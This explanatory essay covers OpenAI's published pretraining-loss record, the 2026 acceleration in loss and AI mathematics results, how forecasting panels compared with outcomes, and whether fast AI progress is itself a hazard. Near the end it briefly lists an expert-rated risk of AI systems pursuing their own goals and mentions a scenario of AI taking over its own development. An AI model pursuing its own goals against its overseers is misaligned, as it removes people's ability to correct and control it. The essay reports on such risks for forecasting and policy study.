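Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of model losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The record covers base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, scored on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki matched some of the losses with abilities. The middle column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

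| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached in his account) | About 50% | New abilities he can't name |

It would be hard to guess from the middle column that a model at 40% could reason through a school exercise and one at 47% would do groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the scale. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities"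 between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss.

thezvi accepts that mathematical ability jumped when OpenAI adopted the model with a loss of 0.76, but notes that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so the lower loss may not have caused the better mathematics. OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods also changed over these years. This evidence shows only that a model with a loss of 0.76 succeeded, and another company's model might need a higher or lower loss to do the same work.

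Pachocki says that the floor, the lowest loss models can reach on this code, is also unknown, and that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps as models approach it. Under the scaling law above with an α of 0.15, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 takes about 3.6 times as much computation if the floor is 0.30. If the floor is 0.60, the same reduction halves the remaining distance to it and takes about 100 times as much. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed in either case.

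### The smooth quantity changed speed

Two days after OpenAI published its data, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window at the old rate, and five or six months at the new one.

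A scaling law relates loss to computation, so it gives a smooth curve over time only if computation and training methods also improve smoothly, and OpenAI's did not. thezvi observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. The older line's fall of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 totals 0.07 to 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The line therefore averages one early drop and a long flat stretch. During that stretch, the time horizons of the best models rose from a few minutes to more than two hours, so loss would have been a poor guide to progress.

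The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also switched to a new tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and this could distort the comparison. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, for example, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, some real progress after GPT-4 is missing from the record, so the older line is too flat and the true acceleration is less than sevenfold. But a switch in 2024 can't by itself explain a sharp fall that began in 2026.

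The measured trend also depends on which text the models are tested on. Raschka says developers are still working out how much code to put in the training data. If OpenAI increased the share of code in 2026, its models would improve more at predicting code than at everything else. Pachocki warns that GPT-2's and GPT-3's performance on code is a poor proxy for their general ability.

Microsoft has since shown how to remove some of these doubts. According to thezvi, the company tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokeniser and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenisers could report loss per byte instead of loss per token.

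The acceleration, if real, may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. gw treats this as the default explanation. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out, but nine months of data are too few to tell whether it will.

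### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected AI models to become that good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But olympiad problems have known answers, so the result did not settle whether AI could do research. Before the 2026 results, Scientific American described AI as useful for searching the literature and proving small parts of larger results, but "still nowhere near" solving major open problems, and surveys had put such achievements decades away.

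Then the results came quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder. On 19 July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). Within two weeks, people announced that two more conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI released ten further results on 1 August, and that the computing for them would have cost customers about $2,000.

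In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company says it put its model to work on the prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The date of the result therefore depended on the model's ability but also on a rumour and a budget, which no measurement of the model could have revealed.

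According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups on 6 October, including results on 90 of the 500 leading open problems. A single model produced them, mostly from one standard prompt and with an average of three hours' computing per solution. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. Even after finishing the model, OpenAI found out which problems it could solve by having it try them.

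djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame, and a famous problem isn't always the hardest, but a forecaster who had extended the 34-year record would have expected one solution at most in those six months.

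The early results were also a misleading sample, because the unit distance result and the two announced in late July all refuted conjectures. They might have suggested that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, but djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Forecasters could have predicted some of this, since the log-odds line for FrontierMath, drawn from the right baseline, came close to the actual score in September 2026. But FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so forecasters could not use the line to predict when a model would start to solve problems whose answers nobody knew.

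Pachocki now thinks that pretraining research could progress as mathematics has, and that an "avalanche" of advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He reasons that people in this field, too, have often overlooked simple ideas for years. But he concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can attempt 4,000 proofs for a few hours each, and a program can check many of them with little compute. To test a new training method, researchers have to train models with it, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones.

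## How panel forecasts compared with what happened

Many forecasts of AI progress have now reached their deadlines, so we can compare them with the results. Even good forecasters miss sometimes. Their median forecasts should be too low about half the time, and one in five results should fall outside their 80% intervals, the ranges they believe have an 80% chance of containing the result. Results that keep landing on the same side of the median, or that fall outside the interval much more often than one time in five, are a worse sign.

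### Exam questions, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

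*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on recognising images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower.

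The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low because of one model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Its developers published the result on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. But forecasters who knew that one model could raise the record so much should have given high scores some probability, and they gave almost none to scores above 20%.

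Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of this. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, but it gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks his forecasts about level with Metaculus's and well ahead of Hypermind's, which were again far off on MMLU. In July 2022, Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would give about 74%.

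A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

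| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

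Across all 38 questions, the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suits both rules. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been a very poor forecast.

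### A better year for benchmark forecasts

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much earlier than most researchers did. Epoch AI helped score the forecasts a year later.

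| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
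| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

About 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. The respondents therefore judged their uncertainty realistically, at least about benchmarks.

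The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The RE-Bench result comes from a Gemini model that attempted five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have scored higher, and the forecast would then have been too low.

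Respondents who explained their overly low Cybench forecasts often expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They knew that developers worked hard to raise those scores and expected them to approach the maximum within the year.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

Forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark scores were less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern about technology was less than a third of the level forecast. Some respondents had expected job losses and AI safety worries to raise public concern, but in 2025 few Americans named technology as the country's main problem.

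The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of a similar rise for autonomy. Both ratings rose. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

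Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so the weapons forecast was not a bad error in itself. The respondents' reasoning was less accurate, because many doubted that a model could usefully help someone with only basic training in biology. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts underestimated the same ability in another study.

### Coding and mathematics since late 2025

The LEAP panel has existed only since 2025, but several of its forecasts are already too low. In November and December 2025, it predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, so a different set could have given a noticeably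 different score. Even so, the forecasting question can no longer resolve below 33%.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared many such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He recalls that in 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

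The largest error was in forecasts about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, the project behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, surveyed researchers again. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. This was later than the previous year's forecast of 27 years, or roughly 2050.

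OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast. An unreleased model had worked on the problem for 88 hours, with thousands of agents running in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

A median forecast of 2054 implies a chance of a little over 2% a year, if a solution is equally likely every year. The median LEAP expert was more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly. Todd gave 7% for the whole period up to December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and says Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

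*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Any such bias was too weak to prevent this error. Portfolio mentions that leading AI companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Their staff are therefore probably under-represented, which may have made the error worse.

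### Forecasts of too much progress

Some forecasters expected AI to move faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over their own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in the first year of their scenario had gone at about 65% of the pace it described. In July they revised this to about 75%.

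The grade depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was slightly faster than a typical path in their original model, but only 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

The scenario clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It also underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Todd adds that Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September 2026, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company at that point.

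If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which shifts the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030 in their model. Neither estimate has been tested, and the first is based on nine months of results.

Earlier panels also overestimated some kinds of progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected too much from robots and game-playing systems and too little from language systems. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and academic publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

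Planned Obsolescence's forecasts for 2026 show how uneven progress can be. In January the blog's author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts in mid-August. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had done mathematics worthy of a leading journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper. But it was far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, and the author couldn't find clear evidence that it had organised a child's birthday party.

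If the forecast probabilities were accurate, AI should complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, it had completed roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The forecasts were therefore reasonable overall, although the author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. The author also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so progress on the list may be faster than progress on ordinary work.

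### Which groups came closest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Todd assessed his own forecasts alongside other people's and chose which ones to compare. He reports that his were better than most, though he also describes his worst mistakes. His judgement of company heads is the hardest to check, because they speak often and informally, and someone who remembers their successful predictions may forget the others. A fair comparison would start from a complete list of their dated claims.

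The 2022 tournament supports part of his ranking. On its four AI questions, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Specialists may have had an advantage because Minerva appeared just as the first round of forecasts was due, and they were more likely to have heard of it. In that round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%.

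Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. On LEAP's question about when AI will complete eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts do. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

A good forecasting record also may not last. Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to that survey, but in early 2026 published an article titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

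### Why the forecasts were too low

Some forecasters started from old figures. The AI Digest survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from the December total would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest is because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than almost anyone expected.

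Others expected growth to slow to its earlier rate. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the older and newer trends. That was sensible given what he knew, but progress continued at the faster rate and then accelerated again.

Todd also admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a percentage score from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, the first is a gain of 0.71 and the second a gain of 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year is therefore predicting that progress will slow sharply.

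LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro show the same pattern. The median expert expected scores to rise from 14% to 33% in four years, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. The best FrontierMath score gained nearly three times as much in log-odds between the end of 2025 and September 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower progress on programming, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points could easily predict such a slowdown without intending to.

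The choice of benchmark also matters, because developers work to raise their scores on difficult new ones. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores rose only slowly as models got larger, and suggested that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Minerva's developers then trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, and the score rose sevenfold. Forecasters who extrapolated from the earlier results did not account for this effort.

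Large errors on a popular benchmark may also say little about AI in general, because developers can concentrate on that benchmark while progress on other tasks stays close to what forecasters expected. Revenue is a useful check because developers can't raise it just by training a model for a test. The AI Digest's respondents, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

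### Working backwards from 3.4 hours

One of LEAP's forecasts is simple enough to reconstruct. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, about 8.4 months later. We can convert this into a doubling time:

number of doublings = log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18

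doubling time = 8.4/1.18 = 7.1 months

That is METR's older estimate. At the faster rate METR had published in January, a doubling every 131 days, 1.5 hours would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, compared with Todd's forecast of six.

On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview. The record had risen by 1.05 doublings in 18 days, while the experts' median forecast was a rise of 1.18 doublings by December. For that forecast to be right, the record could grow by only another 10% in the almost eight months that remained.

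The 80% horizon probably grew by more. In November, METR tested recent models on a new set of tasks and estimated their 50% horizons at about a working week. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was roughly five to 11 times the 80% horizon. If that ratio holds for the newer models, their 80% horizons are roughly four to eight hours.

The calculation shows which growth rate the experts' answer implies, but not how they reached that answer. Some may have extended METR's seven-month trend. Others may have expected faster progress but doubted that METR could measure it, since its tasks were becoming too easy. The record rises in jumps when companies release new models, so one strong model in May is weak evidence about the average growth rate.

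The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours, their forecast for the end of 2026, takes 1.23 doublings. At METR's old rate of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Reaching it in 2030 implies between 29 and 39 months per doubling. The experts' forecasts therefore imply that growth follows METR's old rate through 2026 and then slows sharply. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling.

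### Counting independent mistakes

A dozen forecasts that were all too low are weaker evidence of bias if the errors have the same cause. Minerva alone accounts for the errors in Hypermind's forecast for 2022, Samotsvety's for 2026 and the first-round forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters. Reasoning models later raised scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, so someone who failed to foresee those models would have been wrong about all three because of a single mistake.

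Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case. If n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as informative as this number of independent errors:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as 1.2 independent errors, and ten with a correlation of 0.3 provide as much as 2.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability.

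How strongly the 2022 tournament favours the specialists' view of AI depends on whether its four AI questions were independent. If they were, we can multiply the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results. That gives 0.2% for the specialists and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would favour the specialists' view by about 65 to one. If all four results came from a single surprise, the evidence is closer to that of one typical question, which favours the specialists by only 2.8 to one.

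The forecasters were not independent of one another either. Some tournament participants cited Steinhardt's published results as a warning against underestimating progress. Groups that read the same articles and start from the same published trend tend to make similar errors, so agreement between panels is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

AI progress seems to have been faster than most panels expected on at least two separate occasions, first with the rapid improvement of large language models in 2022 and early 2023, and then with the success of reasoning models since late 2024. This is a reason to raise short-range forecasts of progress, but two surprises are not enough to estimate by how much.

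### From next year to 2050

The tournament's organisers compared each person's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with that person's estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. People who were better at predicting near-term results, such as the next year's benchmarks, were about as worried about later decades as people who were worse at it.

People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Their dispute is largely about whether high benchmark scores bring AI close to doing everything people do, so next year's scores won't settle it.

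Long-range forecasts have changed a great deal, but nobody has been able to score them. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. It was about the same in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The date for automating all occupations was still 2098.

Repeated revisions in one direction may mean the forecasts are flawed. A researcher who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so revisions should be about as likely to go either way. Each year that passes without human-level AI should even push the median slightly later. But most of the change came between two surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, so it could be a single large revision. Different people also answered each survey.

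Older evidence from people who answered twice points the other way. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, matched the answers of 49 researchers from 2016 with their answers in 2019. Their combined date for when AI will be able to do everything moved from 2062 to 2076, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers newly surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. Researchers can move their forecasts for individual milestones decades earlier without changing their view of when AI will be able to do everything.

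Short-range errors still matter for a long-range forecast that depends on the same assumption. An expert who expects human-level AI in 2050 because models improve slowly at mathematics should reconsider after the 2026 results. Those results are much less relevant to an expert who expects the same date because robots are expensive or because companies take decades to reorganise.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will be the first test of its eight-year forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

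## Whether fast progress is itself a hazard

Underestimating the speed of AI progress does not by itself hurt anyone, but many people regard that speed as dangerous. They argue that safeguards, laws and safety tests take time to build, so faster progress leaves less time for them before dangerous abilities arrive. On this view, faster progress makes harm more likely even if people can use every new ability as easily for good as for ill.

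A river that rises three metres in an hour drowns more people than one that takes two days to reach the same height, because fewer people have time to leave. In disaster planners' terms, speed adds to risk mostly by raising vulnerability, since fewer people have protected themselves against a dangerous AI ability when it arrives early.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if some of the work on safeguards takes a long time however much money people spend on it. A parliament may need a year to pass a law, and engineers have to replace some chips by hand because they can't update them remotely. People must also put off this work until they see the need for it. If they do it early, the speed of progress matters much less, just as the speed of a rising river matters less to a city that already has high levees.

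For fast progress to be a hazard in itself, it must also speed up dangerous abilities more than safeguards. If AI finds software flaws twice as fast and also helps engineers fix them twice as fast, defenders have half the time but need only half as much. Faster progress puts them at a disadvantage only if part of the defence, such as getting millions of owners to install the fix, does not speed up as much.

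Finally, fast progress is a hazard only if someone who wants to do harm gets the ability before the safeguards are ready, or an AI system causes harm by malfunctioning. The harm allowed by missing safeguards must also be greater than the harm prevented by early benefits. If rapid progress brought a vaccine forward by three years, for example, it might save more lives than it took.

We can calculate when speed makes a difference. Let s be the number of months it takes to build a safeguard, and d the doubling time of AI systems' task length. Let n be the number of doublings between the level at which people start work on the safeguard and the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Then:

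months without protection = s − n × d

If the result is negative, the safeguard is ready in time.

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous when AI systems can complete 16-hour tasks, and officials start building a two-year safeguard when systems can complete one-hour tasks, four doublings earlier. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, officials have 28 months and finish four months early. At the 3.6 months that METR measured in November 2026, they have 14.4 months and finish almost ten months late. If the safeguard took only a year to build, they would finish in time at either pace. Nobody knows the task length at which any real ability becomes dangerous, but the example shows that faster progress adds to the danger only when a safeguard takes longer to build than the time available.

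### Speed, level and surprise

People sometimes blame speed for harm that has another cause. The table uses the same two-year safeguard, with months counted from when AI systems can complete one-hour tasks.

| Situation | Ability arrives | Work on safeguard starts | Safeguard is ready | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress that officials foresee | Month 28 | Month 0 | Month 24 | None |
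| Fast progress that officials foresee | Month 14 | Month 0 | Month 24 | 10 months |
| Slow progress that surprises them | Month 28 | Month 28 | Month 52 | 24 months |
| Fast progress that surprises them | Month 14 | Month 14 | Month 38 | 24 months |
| No safeguard works | Any month | Any month | Never | No end |

When progress is fast, even officials who foresee the ability perfectly need ten more months to put a safeguard in place. Slower progress or a quicker safeguard could help them, but a better forecast couldn't. When the ability takes officials completely by surprise, people go unprotected for 24 months at either pace, so a better forecast would help more than a slowdown. If no safeguard works, the danger comes from the level of the ability, and slower progress only postpones the danger.

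Fast progress is often also unexpected. Many forecasters guessed too low because they extended an older trend and progress then sped up, so it can be hard to tell whether the speed or the surprise left people unprepared.

### 24 risks and 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm AI might do by 2030. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a full Delphi study from September to November 2025, with feedback between rounds. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

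The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Mitigation reduced the expected severity of every risk, but the average chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

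| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Two of the 24 risks are largely about speed. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries race one another and release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" means regulation does not keep pace with AI. The experts gave these a 14% to 17% chance of leading to catastrophe under business as usual.

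Mitigation cut the figure for competitive dynamics by more than half, which suggests that the experts thought policy could do a lot to limit racing. Saeri and colleagues caution that the highest-rated risks had the most room to fall. But the figure for competitive dynamics fell by a larger proportion than the figure for dangerous capabilities, which started higher.

The team's two scenarios differ only in safeguards. Each expert had to imagine how fast AI would progress, and none was asked how a faster or slower pace would change the danger. The results therefore show that these experts believe safeguards reduce harm, which is only one part of the argument that fast progress is dangerous. To test the rest, the team could have asked each expert for the chance of catastrophe if task length doubled every seven months, and again if it doubled every three or four.

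### Do the percentages fit together?

Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% if all 18 would happen together or not at all, and 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they are independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined chance. They warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, so readers should not infer that a catastrophe is very likely. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

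Anyone who accepts all the panel's averages must put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, because it can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one. If the risks were independent, the chance would be at least 93%.

However the risks are correlated, the expected number that turn catastrophic is the sum of their 24 probabilities. The probabilities of the five risks that the panel rated most severe add up to 0.9. Another 13 risks have at least 10% each and the remaining six at least 5% each, which brings the total to about 2.5. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, an average of about 12 of the 24 risks would have to turn catastrophic whenever any did.

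One disaster could count under several headings, but probably not 12, because the list includes environmental harm, toxic content and AI that works worse for some groups of people. If a disaster typically counted under four headings, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 60%. Anyone who thinks that is too high would also have to reject some of the 24 averages.

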